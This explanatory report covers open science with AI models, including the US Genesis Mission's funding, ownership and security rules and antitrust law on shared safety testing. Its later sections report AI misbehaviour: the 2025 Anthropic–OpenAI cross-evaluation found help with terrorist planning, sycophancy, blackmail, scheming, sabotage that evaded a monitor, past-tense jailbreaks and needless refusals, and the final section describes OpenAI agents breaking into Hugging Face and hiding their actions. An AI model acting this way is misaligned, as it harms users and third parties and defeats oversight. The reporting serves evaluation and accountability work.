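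Only 372 of about 4,000 problems (9%) led to a published family of results. If the average of three hours covers only the successes, and each failed attempt took as long, the total would be about 32 hours per family. OpenAI has not published the problems its model failed to solve, so outsiders cannot tell whether it fails more often in geometry than in algebra. Sutherland wants the company to release them. Willison (2026) had noticed the same gap in August, when OpenAI published ten earlier proofs and gave a cost of under $2,000 for each, but not the number of failed attempts.

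A valid proof may not be new. In October 2025 OpenAI staff claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model had instead found existing solutions in the literature, as The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains.

| Claim | What an outsider needs to test it |
|---|---|
| A Lean proof is valid | The files, and someone who can read the formal statement |
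| An unformalised proof is valid | The manuscript and an expert's time |
| A theorem is new | A search of the literature |
| DNA repeats sit beside the enzyme's gene | The virus's DNA sequence |
| One agent found a proof from one prompt | The model, the prompt and the settings |
| Claude did not learn from Mestre's drafts | Anthropic's training data |

### Where checking the answer is enough

Mathematicians can check a proof without rerunning the model that produced it, so a theorem remains just as certain after a company retires the model. The same is true in the parts of computer science where an algorithm comes with a proof. However, mathematicians can't study how the model arrived at the proof.

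Laboratory scientists can often check a closed model's findings too, but at greater expense. Other biologists can look for the ART repeats and test the enzyme without access to Claude. According to Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus*, Anthropic's experiments confirmed that the repeats produce small RNA molecules in bacteria, but its scientists have not yet shown that the enzyme works or what the system does. Each test takes skilled people and equipment, so a laboratory choosing among hundreds of a model's suggestions would want to know how often earlier ones failed. The company may be the only one with that record.

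When a researcher uses a closed model as a measuring instrument, others need to be able to repeat the measurement as well as check the results. Suppose a sociologist has a closed model sort 100,000 social media posts by political opinion. If she publishes the posts and labels, readers can check a sample by hand, but once the company replaces the model, they can't repeat the measurement or apply it to next year's posts. The Bodleian's librarians are better placed because they can compare a transcription with the original page. A hospital that uses a model to suggest diagnoses can compare them with later test results, but has to repeat the comparison whenever the model changes.

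Research on AI itself depends most on the process, because it studies the model's behaviour. A finding that a model deceives its users 5% of the time means little if nobody can run that version again. A fully open model such as OLMo is the better choice for this work, and for the sociologist's, wherever it is capable enough, because a university can keep a copy and run the same version ten years later.

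## The Genesis Mission: US national laboratories, universities and companies

Scientists who want a large model they can keep and inspect have also tried building one together. In November 2023 Argonne National Laboratory, a US government laboratory near Chicago, announced the Trillion Parameter Consortium, an international group of laboratories, universities and companies formed to build large open models for science. The founding members included Ai2, the Japanese research institute RIKEN, the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, Intel and Nvidia. They hoped to share the work of preparing scientific data, writing training software and testing models, so that each supercomputing centre would not have to do it all alone.

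The consortium has mostly produced working groups and conferences, while its members have trained their models separately, as Ai2 did with OLMo. Argonne's project, AuroraGPT, set out to train models on scientific text and data using the laboratory's Aurora supercomputer, which has more than 60,000 Intel chips. The early AuroraGPT models had about 7 billion parameters, less than 1% of the trillion that the consortium is named after. Training them gave Argonne's engineers practice on an unusual machine, but scientists who only wanted an open model of that size could use OLMo 2.

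The US government's Genesis Mission has much more money, and one department, the Department of Energy, runs it. It connects the department's 17 national laboratories, including Argonne, with universities and most of the large American AI companies.

### The executive order

President Trump launched the mission on 24 November 2025 with Executive Order 14363, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025). The order makes the energy secretary responsible for a single secure platform. The platform is to combine supercomputers, cloud computing, scientific datasets, AI models for particular sciences, AI agents that plan and assess experiments, and robotic laboratories that carry them out. It can include companies' private data as well as public data.

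Federal agencies have paid for decades of experiments, and the order describes the resulting data as the largest collection of its kind in the world. Much of it is not yet fit for training a model. In FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funking*, Darío Gil, the under secretary for science who directs the mission, says data can be downloadable without being ready for AI. Laboratory teams had prepared hundreds of datasets by November 2026.

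Gil used to run IBM's research division. According to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS* (2026), he wants to double, within a decade, the productivity and impact of the $1 trillion that the United States spends on research and development each year.

The order presents the mission as part of a race for technological dominance and compares it to the Manhattan Project. Patrick McCray, a historian of science at the University of California, Santa Barbara, compared President Trump's letter to his science adviser with those President Roosevelt sent to his. *Trump administration launches $5B AI initiative aimed at advancing science* (Riddle, 2026) reports that McCray found less about fighting disease in Trump's letter and more about getting ahead. A government seeking technological dominance has a reason to share results among its own laboratories and companies while limiting what goes abroad.

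### What section 5(c) requires

Section 5(c) of the order requires the energy secretary to arrange for agencies to work with outside partners through CRADAs, user-facility access or other agreements, in a way that keeps federal research secure and benefits the public as much as possible. It then gives the secretary four tasks.

The secretary must write standard agreements, including ones for using data and sharing models. A data-use agreement can specify whether a partner may train a model on a dataset or only analyse it. A model-sharing agreement has to specify who may run, modify and pass on the weights. It should also cover what happens to a finished model if a partner later withdraws its data, since one dataset's influence is hard to remove from the weights. OpenAI concluded in 2019 that no single contract would suit all its GPT-2 partners, and the Department of Energy has far more partners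 with far more varied data.

The order also requires clear policies on who owns inventions, who can license and sell them, and how partners protect trade secrets, including for discoveries from experiments directed by AI. Such discoveries pose a problem for patent law, because a US appeals court ruled in 2022 that an inventor must be a human being. Suppose a company's model picks a compound, a robot at a national laboratory makes it, and a university chemist recognises its use. All three institutions have some claim to the result, so they need to agree on how to share the rights before the experiment starts.

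Another task is to set uniform security standards for outsiders who use the mission's data, models or computers. These users must comply with the rules on classification, privacy and export controls. A small college would presumably have to meet the same standards as Microsoft, which could afford to do so more easily.

Lastly, the secretary must set up procedures to ensure the "highest standards" of vetting for anyone who wants access. The order doesn't define these standards or mention citizenship, which left room for the later dispute about Chinese researchers.

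The order sets deadlines for building the platform but none for these four tasks. It also does not require anyone to publish a model, its weights or its training data. It mentions publications only in section 6, which includes them among the results the secretary must report to the president each year. Whether the mission's work is open therefore depends mostly on the agreements the department signs.

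### The cloud, the models and the weapons work

The department began paying for the platform's parts within weeks. In December 2025 it announced $320 million for AI projects in science, largely at the national laboratories (Zhang, 2025, *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape*). Argonne received $30 million of this for the Transformational AI Models Consortium, which builds scientific models from the laboratories' data. The platform's American Science Cloud stores models and data and makes them available to researchers.

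University teams can contribute to both. The models consortium has funded small pilot teams, and the department may add successful models from other projects to the cloud. The department can let scientists use a model on the cloud without publishing the model's weights.

The mission's stated aims include nuclear weapons research. FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026) lists new challenges that include using AI agents to speed up the design of weapons components. But weapons research has a separate route from the mission's civilian projects. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a partly independent agency inside the department, looks after the US nuclear arsenal. It is not among the six offices that issued the mission's main call for research proposals. Its laboratories can still join the civilian projects, and Los Alamos leads seven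 of them.

The separation makes sense for openness. A university physicist can work on the civilian side without a security clearance, and the department has less reason to make a rare-earth mining project as secret as weapons research. The separation protects openness less if researchers use the same models and datasets on both sides, because the department might then restrict a civilian model that turned out to be useful for weapons.

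### From a lost grant to a new one

Farren Isaacs, a synthetic biologist at Yale, learned in January 2026 that a federal grant he was trying to renew would end. His laboratory was already developing AI methods for designing synthetic genomes, so he submitted a proposal on that work to the Genesis Mission and won funding. The terms of his award aren't public, but the department's rules set out what a university team like his must do.

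The department issued its call for proposals on 17 March 2026, with $293.76 million available. The call covers 21 areas, from manufacturing to nuclear physics, according to Inside Government Contracts' *DOE Announces a New Funding Opportunity Under the Genesis Mission* (2026). The department offered two kinds of award. Phase I, for small teams, pays each team $500,000 to $750,000, including overheads, for nine months of work to test whether AI improves a particular piece of research.

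The Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2026), the full text of the call, required partners from at least two of three groups: national laboratories and scientific user facilities, companies, and universities or nonprofits. A university therefore could not apply alone. A partner counted even if it received no money, as long as it contributed ideas to the project.

Each institution could lead only one application in each narrow subject, so a university with two good proposals in the same subject had to drop one or have another institution lead it. In *Genesis Mission*, a guide for its researchers, Mississippi State University tells them to find partners early and explains that it has simplified its internal selection because there were so many subjects. The department moved the deadline from 28 April to 1 May, which gave applicants 45 days in total.

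The Department of Energy received more than 5,000 proposals and had started 297 projects by October, or about 6%. MeriTalk's *DOE Announces First 278 Genesis Mission Projects* reports that universities led 168 of the first 278 projects (60%), national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofits four. The programme's publicity, however, is mostly about supercomputers and technology companies.

A small team in Phase I has about six months before the Department of Energy decides whether it can apply for Phase II, which pays for three years. The department's *Frequently Asked Questions about the Genesis Mission* (2026) explains that Phase II pays three to five times the yearly rate of Phase I. A nine-month Phase I award of $500,000 to $750,000 is equivalent to about $667,000 to $1 million a year, so a Phase II award ranges from about $2 million to $5 million a year, or $6 million to $15 million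 in total. Only a small fraction of teams will receive Phase II awards, and funding for the others will end after Phase I.

In nine months, a team can train a model on existing data, but it may struggle to make and test the genomes the model designs. The department allows up to three extra months before its decision if a team needs to finish experiments. It still favours projects that can show a measurable gain quickly over ones that might take years to produce results.

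### Where the computer time comes from

An award does not include time on the department's supercomputers. According to MIT (2026), which posted an AI-written summary of the department's webinar for applicants, officials expected demand for the machines to exceed supply and planned to allocate time separately after choosing the winners. They asked applicants to bring computing and data from existing partnerships where possible.

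In April the department added the availability of computing to the factors it could consider when choosing between proposals. This helps universities that own a large cluster or have a company willing to lend one. A small college could apply to NAIRR for computer time, but it might not get enough before its nine months ran out.

### Who owns the results

The department uses "other transaction" agreements for these awards, which give it more freedom to negotiate terms than an ordinary grant. It either pays when a team reaches agreed milestones or reimburses its costs. According to MeriTalk, teams typically keep their inventions and the government gets the right to use them. The call has different rules for data and software:

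| Material | What the government may do with it |
|---|---|
| Private data that a company brings to the project | Inspect it, but normally not demand a copy |
| Data that the team first produces under the award | Use and publish it for any purpose |
| New data that the department agrees to protect | Keep it confidential for up to five years, or longer in some cases |
| Software and other works in which the team claims copyright | Copy, adapt and distribute them to the public |
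| Details of an invention the team may patent | Keep them confidential for a reasonable time while the team applies |

These terms give the government more power to publish than a company would usually accept. The government can distribute new software to everyone, even though the team that wrote it holds the copyright. But the government doesn't have to use that power, and before signing, a company can ask the department to protect new data.

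The table has no row for model weights, which could arguably count as either data or software. Either way, the government could normally distribute weights that a team produces from scratch. The government's rights are harder to predict if the team further trains a company's private model on public data, because the new weights contain the company's work as well as the team's. The model-sharing agreements that section 5(c) requires would need to specify them.

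### What the team has to publish

Under the call, teams are expected to publish their scientific results in peer-reviewed journals or make them public in some other way, and the papers must be free to read. Teams must also write a plan for managing and sharing their data. Phase I teams submit the plan at the time of the award, and Phase II teams include it in their application.

Isaacs could probably meet the duty to publish with a paper describing a new genome and how well it worked. He might not have to release the model that designed it. Ai2 publishes much more than that with OLMo, but a biologist who wants to test the genome may need only the paper.

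The duty to publish is one of the call's administrative provisions, which, according to the call, may not apply to awards under other-transaction agreements. None of these provisions apply to the national laboratories, which work under their own contracts with the department. A university should therefore check that its final agreement protects its right to publish, especially if a company is on the team. As explained earlier, the university could also lose its exemption from export controls if it gives the company a veto over publication.

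### The numbers and their dates

Officials have announced so many totals that it is easy to combine figures from different months:

| Date | Announcement |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | Agreements with 24 organisations, mostly companies |
| February 2026 | 26 national challenges, and a consortium for outside partners |
| 17 March 2026 | Call for proposals worth $293.76 million |
| 22 July 2026 | First 278 projects, 33 challenges, over $800 million from consortium members, over $5 billion from other agencies |
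| 8 October 2026 | 18 more awards, a total of 297 projects, $2.4 billion from 11 partners |
| November 2026 | About 70 consortium members and $2.5 billion from partners |

The Genesis Mission Consortium, launched in February, is a forum where members meet and find collaborators. It had about 40 members in July. A team does not have to join the consortium to apply for the research awards, and winning an award does not make it a member.

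According to The Vanguard USA's *DOE funds 12 Genesis Mission Phase II projects with $159M*, the October round had 12 large awards and six small ones. Added to the first 278 projects, these make 296, one fewer than the department's total.

The Vanguard USA describes the 12 large awards as a second stage for projects that had already shown results. But the small teams chosen in July had not yet reached their six-month review. The 12 teams must have applied directly for Phase II, which the rules allowed if a team believed it had already done the equivalent of Phase I. The awards average $13.25 million, near the top of the expected range, so they probably went to established groups. It is too early to know whether the small awards will lead to anything larger.

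The other agencies' $5 billion is also not fully settled. FedScoop counted 20 participating agencies in July and around 15 in November. The Defense Department accounts for a large part of the money, with over $200 million for the 2026 financial year and more than $1.3 billion planned for 2027, which would depend on Congress. The National Science Foundation has announced over $400 million for 20 test sites and $100 million for preparing datasets. The dataset funding could increase openness the most if the datasets are as freely available as the Protein Data Bank, which FedScoop names as the model.

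### Cash and credits

FedScoop describes the $2.5 billion from partners as computing, access to models, tokens (units of prepaid use) "and more". It is not a fund that the department can spend, and none of the largest commitments has been described as cash.

The largest commitments in October were $1 billion from Nvidia, $500 million from AMD and $200 million from OpenAI, according to *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026). These three make up 71% of the $2.4 billion. In July, Google promised $40 million in tokens and cloud credits, according to the American Institute of Physics. The October total probably includes the July commitments, because the two totals together would exceed the $2.5 billion that the Department of Energy reported in November.

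UA.News' *US DOE announces $159M in AI grants for science*, relaying a report by Science News, puts the department's first-year spending on the awards at $434 million. The partners' contributions are nominally almost six times as large, but their credits can't pay for students, technicians and chemicals, as the public money can. The two figures may also cover different periods, since the large awards last three years and the partners have not said how quickly researchers can use their credits.

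As with Nvidia's contribution to OMAI, a credit's face value can exceed what it costs the company. If a company charges $10 for tokens that cost it $4 to produce, a $200 million pledge of tokens costs it $80 million, or less if researchers leave some unused. The pledges are still valuable to a scientist who would otherwise pay full price, but they are also a cheap way for a company to find users.

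The department has stricter rules for companies inside the research teams. A company must use non-federal sources to cover at least 20% of the cost of its own part of a research project, or half if the work is a demonstration or commercial application. It can contribute staff time or services instead of cash, but it cannot value donated property above the market price.

### Anthropic leaves and returns

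The mission can also lose companies that supply its models. Anthropic was among the first 24 partners. In late February 2026 it got into a dispute with the Defense Department, and the administration banned its products across the government. By mid-March, Anthropic was no longer on the mission's list of collaborators, which included 23 technology companies, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department sets up $293M funding opportunity for Genesis Mission teams*. The Department of Energy said it was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and its uses of the company's technology.

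In October Anthropic was again among the companies contributing to the mission. A laboratory that had built its research around Claude would have faced months of uncertainty because of a dispute unrelated to its science. The mission does not rely on a single supplier, so most teams could have moved to another company's model, although they would have had to repeat tests.

### Should Chinese nationals work in the laboratories?

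In January 2026, Republican senators wrote a letter seeking to bar Chinese nationals from the national laboratories. But the call that the department issued two months later allowed researchers of any nationality to lead or join a project if they had the legal right to do the work where it took place.

The department screens for foreign ties. Senior staff must certify that they don't belong to a "malign foreign talent recruitment program". These include programmes in which a foreign government pays a researcher to hand over unpublished American work or to hide the arrangement from a funder. If a team learns that a member belongs to one, it must notify the department within five working days. Researchers can still publish, attend international conferences and write references for foreign students, unless an institution or recruitment programme on a US government list funds or runs the activity.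 Senior staff also take research-security training, and every award gets a separate security review.

Foreign institutions face tighter limits than foreign individuals. They can join a team but not lead one, and the American applicant has to show that no domestic partner could offer the same skills or resources.

Supporters of a ban can argue that this system relies too heavily on honest answers. A researcher working secretly for a foreign government would not admit it on a form. China's intelligence law obliges citizens to cooperate with state intelligence work, and officials can pressure a scientist's family in China. The Genesis platform also makes a single insider more dangerous, since it is meant to bring together data that used to be spread across many laboratories.

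But citizenship is a poor measure of risk, because a ban on Chinese citizens would exclude a doctoral student with no ties to the Chinese government and would not stop an American whom that government was paying. The laboratories would also lose people they could not easily replace, since many of the scientists who train in AI at American universities come from China. The department could deal with most of the risk by restricting individual datasets and models according to how much harm their loss would do, which the order's vetting rules allow.

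The case for a nationality rule is stronger for weapons research, where security clearances already exclude most foreigners. Most results from unclassified work on enzymes or fusion will be published anyway, so a ban would protect little. Directive 189 would also be an obstacle unless Congress passed a law.

### When harmless datasets become sensitive together

Putting the laboratories' data on one platform creates a risk that vetting each dataset separately can't remove. Suppose one dataset records a factory's hourly electricity use, another lists its deliveries of a special steel, and a third describes how that steel behaves under extreme pressure. Each could be harmless on its own, but someone who combined them might work out how quickly the factory makes weapon parts.

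Security officials have long known about this problem. President Obama's 2009 order on classified information allowed officials to classify a compilation of unclassified facts if it revealed something that the separate facts did not. AI makes such combinations easier to find. An analyst used to need a good idea of what to look for, but an AI agent can try thousands of combinations and report the ones that fit together.

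The number of combinations also grows much faster than the number of datasets. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs and n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 groups of three in a collection of n datasets, so 300 datasets give 44,850 pairs and about 4.5 million groups of three. Officials could perhaps review all 300 datasets, but not every combination.

When officials realise that two datasets are dangerous in combination, they can withdraw access to one of them. But once a model has been trained on both, they would have to withdraw the whole model, including any downloaded copies.

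The Genesis order requires partners to comply with classification rules but has no separate provision for combined data. Gil told FedScoop in February that his teams attack their own systems with AI to find weaknesses (*Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year*). This protects well against break-ins, but less well against an authorised scientist, or an AI agent working for one, who combines the answers to permitted questions.

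The platform could record which datasets each user combines and require a review before the most sensitive ones are used together. The department could also have AI agents search for dangerous combinations before outsiders get access, on the same principle as Gil's simulated attacks. Both measures would produce false alarms. Since almost any dataset might become sensitive in some combination, a cautious official could justify restricting nearly all of them. The department would do better to restrict a previously public dataset only after identifying a specific, plausible harm.

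### Did the mission take money from other research?

Critics say that Genesis has moved money from other science into AI. A contributor to the blog discussion *NSF National Science Board and politics* (2026) called it a new label for spending already planned, some of which would shift from academic and laboratory research to AI companies. The contributor noted that OpenAI alone was valued at about 100 times the $8.5 billion or so that the department's Office of Science receives each year. Asad Ramzanali, a former White House science official, welcomed the $293 million call but worried about the president's proposal to cut the National Science Foundation's budget by 55%, from about $8.8 billion to $4.0 billion (Liu, 2026, *Trump’s $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*).

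Gil disputes reports that his office was diverting research funds to the mission, according to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026). His office can also point to the $8.4 billion that the Office of Science received under him that year, and to the record $9.8 billion operating budget of its ten laboratories (*2026 Futurist Awards Spotlight DOE’s Genesis Mission*, 2026).

Those totals are not conclusive, because an office can move money between programmes without changing its total. The department's documents partly support the critics. The March call used money from "prior and current fiscal year funds", so Congress had approved it before the department issued the call. But some of the mission's money was always meant for AI. A budget law of July 2025, which the call cites as one of its legal bases, set aside $150 million for preparing the laboratories' data and starting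 work on AI models for science.

The complaint about money going to AI companies looks weaker. The department expected companies to receive at most about 20% of the $293.76 million research budget, or about $59 million. Companies outnumbered universities, laboratories and nonprofits among participants in the first 278 projects, according to Wilkinson, but they led only 19. They may gain more from inventions and new customers than from the awards.

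Isaacs's experience fits both accounts. He lost one federal grant and won another that required him to focus on AI. But the notice about his old grant came in January, two months before the department issued its call, and nothing shows that money from the old grant funded the new one. Scientists who have no use for AI in their work did not have the same second chance. Riddle reports that the administration has ended or frozen thousands of grants that it said did not match its priorities.

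The pressure on other research could increase. Both houses of Congress rejected the White House's request for a $1.2 billion AI and quantum office in the department for 2027. The Senate's draft in November allowed up to about $468 million for work related to Genesis in three of the department's offices. Gil said the funding was too small for the effect the mission should have. If Congress doesn't provide more, the department will have to accept a smaller programme or find money elsewhere in its budget. Outsiders could see which option it had chosen if it listed the programmes that shrank to pay for each Genesis award.

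### The first annual report

The order gave the energy secretary one year, until 24 November 2026, to submit the first annual report. The report goes to the president through his science adviser and the budget office. The order does not require anyone to publish it.

Gil's office issued a public progress report for the mission's first anniversary, along with an open letter from Gil to colleagues. The report has not been identified as the one section 6 requires. Published accounts of it list about 300 teams, 33 challenges, more than 70 partners and $2.5 billion in commitments. They give no number of publications, although section 6 requires the secretary's report to cover publications.

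A count of papers would not mean much yet, since the department chose the first university teams only in July. The next report, in late 2027, will be a better test, because the small teams' projects should have ended by then. The department could also count the datasets and models that anyone can download. Otherwise a project that publishes one paper about a private model will look as open as one that releases everything.

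### An allied programme instead

Genesis is a national programme with some foreign partners. Potomac Officers Club reports that in June 2026 the department announced its first international partnership, a $1 billion research effort with two Japanese ministries. American laboratories and Japanese institutes will form joint teams, which will first work on laboratory systems that use AI and robots.

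Belfield's proposal for allied training runs goes much further. The governments would share control, and countries would have a reason to join because they would get access to the chips needed for the largest training runs. Belfield argues that such a project could be safer, more secure, more legitimate and less prone to misuse than one run by a single company or country. It would also have less reason to cut corners on safety if it replaced several competing efforts.

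The main difficulty is that the project might not replace the American companies, which already have the chips and the staff. Governments would have to persuade or compel them to take part. China would be outside the project and could see it as a threat, which might intensify the race that Belfield wants to slow. If the project succeeded, a small group of governments would control an extremely powerful technology, and researchers in other countries would depend on those governments' goodwill for access.

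Genesis provides some practical experience of this kind of collaboration, but very little at the scale a frontier programme would need. The department has shown that it can get rival companies, universities and laboratories into joint projects within a year. However, it mostly pays scientists to apply AI to their own subjects, and does not try to train a model to compete with the leading companies' best. Its $434 million in first-year awards is about what Anthropic spends on compute and infrastructure in four days. An allied programme at the frontier would need governments either to spend tens of billions of dollars a year or to let the companies pay and accept that they would have a large say in how the models were used.

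## Safety tests shared between rival companies and outside evaluators

Testing each other's finished models requires much less of rival companies than building a model together, as they would in an allied training programme. In June and July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own safety tests on the other's models, and both published their results on 27 August.

### What the two companies tested

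*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which answer directly, and o3 and o4-mini, which reason at length first. OpenAI (2025) tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

The public could already use all six models, and the testers reached them through the same interface as paying developers. Each company relaxed some of the safety filters outside its models that would have interfered with the tests. OpenAI could read Claude's reasoning, but Anthropic had to leave out tests that depend on reading a model's private reasoning.

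In Anthropic's largest test, a version of Claude played the user in more than a thousand long simulated conversations. Another copy of Claude scored the results, usually with the tested model's identity hidden. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped with plainly harmful requests, including planning terrorist attacks, when the developer's standing instructions encouraged this. Opus 4 resisted more, and o3 and Sonnet 4 were the most cautious. All the models except o3 showed some sycophancy, meaning they flattered users or agreed with them too readily.

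Anthropic also gave each model an ordinary task and a secret harmful one, while another model monitored it for sabotage. The Claude models completed more of the harmful tasks unnoticed, mostly because they were better at using tools in Anthropic's setup.

OpenAI tested whether the models put a developer's instructions above a user's, resist jailbreaks, admit ignorance and avoid scheming (deception in pursuit of a goal). To test jailbreaks, it disguised each of 60 forbidden questions in about 20 ways. The Claude models were weakest when the question was phrased in the past tense, as if it were about history. To test scheming, OpenAI ran 13 scenarios 100 times each, and o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates of scheming.

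| Test | Run by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Needless refusals in extreme scenarios | Anthropic | o3 about 4%, Sonnet 4 under 1% |
| Blackmail in a staged scenario | Anthropic | o3 9%, o4-mini 1% |
| Keeping a password secret | OpenAI | Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all 100% |
| Refusing factual questions, without web search | OpenAI | Claude models up to 70% |

Neither company claimed its comparison was exact. Anthropic's software was built for Claude and made OpenAI's models use tools in an unfamiliar format, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors in about 6% of conversations. The software also couldn't run o3-pro, OpenAI's flagship reasoning model. OpenAI had developed most of its scheming scenarios against its own smaller models, so the scenarios may miss weaknesses specific to Claude. Both companies tested the models in invented situations designed to be difficult, so the percentages don't show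 how often the models misbehave in ordinary use.

### What a rival can find

A company tends to test for the faults it has already seen. Anthropic designed its blackmail scenarios around Claude's known problems, and the exercise showed that OpenAI's models sometimes behaved the same way. Bowman and colleagues point out that such scenarios can be designed in too many ways for any single team to explore them all. OpenAI found it useful that Anthropic had tested for things outside OpenAI's usual benchmarks, such as whistleblowing.

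Testing unfamiliar models can also expose faults in the test. OpenAI's automatic grader often marked a response as a failure when the model had declined tactfully or steered the user towards something harmless. This happened more often with the Claude models than with OpenAI's own. After checking many examples by hand, OpenAI concluded that grader errors explained most of the apparent gap on jailbreak tests between Claude and OpenAI's reasoning models.

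A rival may also question a compromise that a developer has got used to. For every 100 questions about music, Sonnet 4 refused 81, got about 5 right and got about 14 wrong, while Opus 4 refused 62 and got about 19 right and 19 wrong. OpenAI's models nearly always tried to answer and got more right, but also made many more mistakes. Whether that is better depends on how much a wrong answer harms the user.

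A competitor has an incentive to look hard for faults and perhaps to exaggerate them. The companies reduced the risk of exaggeration by exchanging results before publication, and each knew that the other was about to publish too. The larger weakness is that they tested only models already on the market, so the results could not affect the decision to release them.

### Why companies hesitate to repeat it

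Bowman and colleagues expect such exercises to remain a small part of Anthropic's safety testing because they take so much organising. Without a shared standard, each company has to adapt its software to the other's models and then work out whether a bad score reflects the model or the adaptation. OpenAI wanted more standardisation and thought government institutes could help.

Testing unreleased models would be more useful, but a rival could learn what a company is about to launch and how good it is. A developer that sees a rival's test questions can also train its next model to pass them. Anthropic avoids some of this difficulty by publishing several of its tests, although a published test is even easier to train for.

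Competition law may be another obstacle. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) argues that US companies avoid deeper cooperation partly because they fear antitrust action. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts usually condemn agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output without considering any benefits. They judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

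Felstead thinks most shared testing would probably survive the rule of reason. But an investigation is expensive even for a company that wins, and private plaintiffs can sue as well as the government. In 2024 Anthropic asked regulators for guidance on what safety cooperation the law allows.

The antitrust risk is greater if the companies agree to act on the results. Suppose two developers use the same auditor, and each promises to pause work when the other's model fails a test. One company's failure would reduce the other's output, which a court might treat as an illegal restriction. Felstead suggests that an independent auditor and objective tests would help the companies argue for the rule of reason. If a law required the pause, pausing would not break antitrust law.

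### Would the legal remedies cover incidents?

Felstead proposes several remedies, mainly to encourage joint testing and the exchange of safety information. Incident reports are a harder case because a company may need to warn its rivals within hours, possibly before it knows what went wrong.

| Remedy | Test results | Incident reports |
|---|---|---|
| Existing law on joint research | Probably covered, under a contract | Covered only if the contract provides for them |
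| New exemption for sharing information on AI risks | Covered if they concern such a risk | Covered |
| New guidelines from the antitrust agencies | Depends on the wording | Depends on the wording |
| Advance letter from the Justice Department | Covers the plan submitted | Covers the plan submitted |

The existing law, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993, guarantees that joint research ventures will be judged under the rule of reason. Ventures that notify the government can also limit any damages to the actual loss instead of three times that amount. The law defines these ventures to include testing models and exchanging research information. But the guarantee applies only to companies making or performing a contract, so an engineer who phones a competitor with an urgent warning might not be protected. The law also excludes agreements that restrict the supply of a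 product, so Felstead would amend it to allow temporary pauses for safety.

The proposed exemption is best suited to sharing information about incidents. It is modelled on a 2015 law that lets companies share information about cyberattacks. A draft by the Law Reform Institute would extend this to sharing information for preventing, investigating or mitigating "a frontier model risk". The 2015 law may already cover part of an incident in which an AI agent attacks another company, but it would not obviously cover a developer's discovery that its model had been lying to its staff.

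The proposed guidelines would revive a document that the antitrust agencies withdrew in December 2024. That document presumed some collaborations lawful, such as those whose partners together held no more than 20% of a market. The leading AI companies would probably exceed that share, so Felstead wants an explicit exception for safety research. But guidelines wouldn't stop private lawsuits, and a new administration could change them.

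Companies can already ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a plan. In 2025 Felstead knew of no AI developer that had done so, and suggested that they might fear a non-committal answer. They may also have other worries greater than antitrust, especially as Anthropic and OpenAI carried out the 2025 exercise without any new law. The exemption would still be worth having for urgent warnings. But it would only allow companies to share, not require them to, and a developer with an embarrassing incident would still have commercial reasons to keep quiet.

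### The standing bodies

The companies' own channel for sharing safety information is the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 it announced an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Taking part is voluntary, and Felstead found very few public details of how the agreement works. The public mostly sees the forum's technical papers and the independent research that its AI Safety Fund supports.

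The US government's consortium was much broader, with more than 200 members, including universities, companies and civil-society groups. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched it in February 2024. Members joined through cooperative research and development agreements (CRADAs) and worked on guidance for testing models and managing their risks. In March 2025, under the Trump administration, NIST sent members a new agreement that dropped AI safety and fairness from the skills it wanted from them and gave priority to reducing "ideological bias". That June, the government changed the name of the consortium's parent body from the AI Safety Institute to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The centre kept testing models, but with more emphasis on national security and American competitiveness.

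The UK AI Security Institute runs its own tests on AI models, often before their release. Companies give it access voluntarily and it cannot force them to, so it has to stay on good terms with them. It can tell them about dangerous details that it leaves out of public reports, such as the one on Mythos Preview. As a government institute, it can also handle classified information about weapons, which a university usually can't.

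### An outside investigation at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the main model involved was used only inside the company. A test like the 2025 exercise would not have included it.

OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate the AI attack on Hugging Face: two from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety. METR and Redwood published a single joint report, and OpenAI published a separate one, although *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) refers to reports from two independent firms.

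METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms of the investigation. On 29 July the parties agreed on seven questions about what the agents did, what instructions they had and how they reasoned, cooperated and hid their actions. The questions did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the breach, the company's plans to prevent another or how training had produced the behaviour. According to The Decoder, the kind of investigation METR has proposed includes tracing misconduct to its causes in training and could take weeks or months.

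The researchers planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts of agents' work, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out that the set was incomplete, OpenAI gave them 1,196 more, some of them duplicates. To check the larger collection, they picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and tried to trace each to its sender. They concluded that the collection included transcripts from the agents responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the main message board. Their account would have been much poorer if they had been limited to a fixed set of documents chosen by the company.

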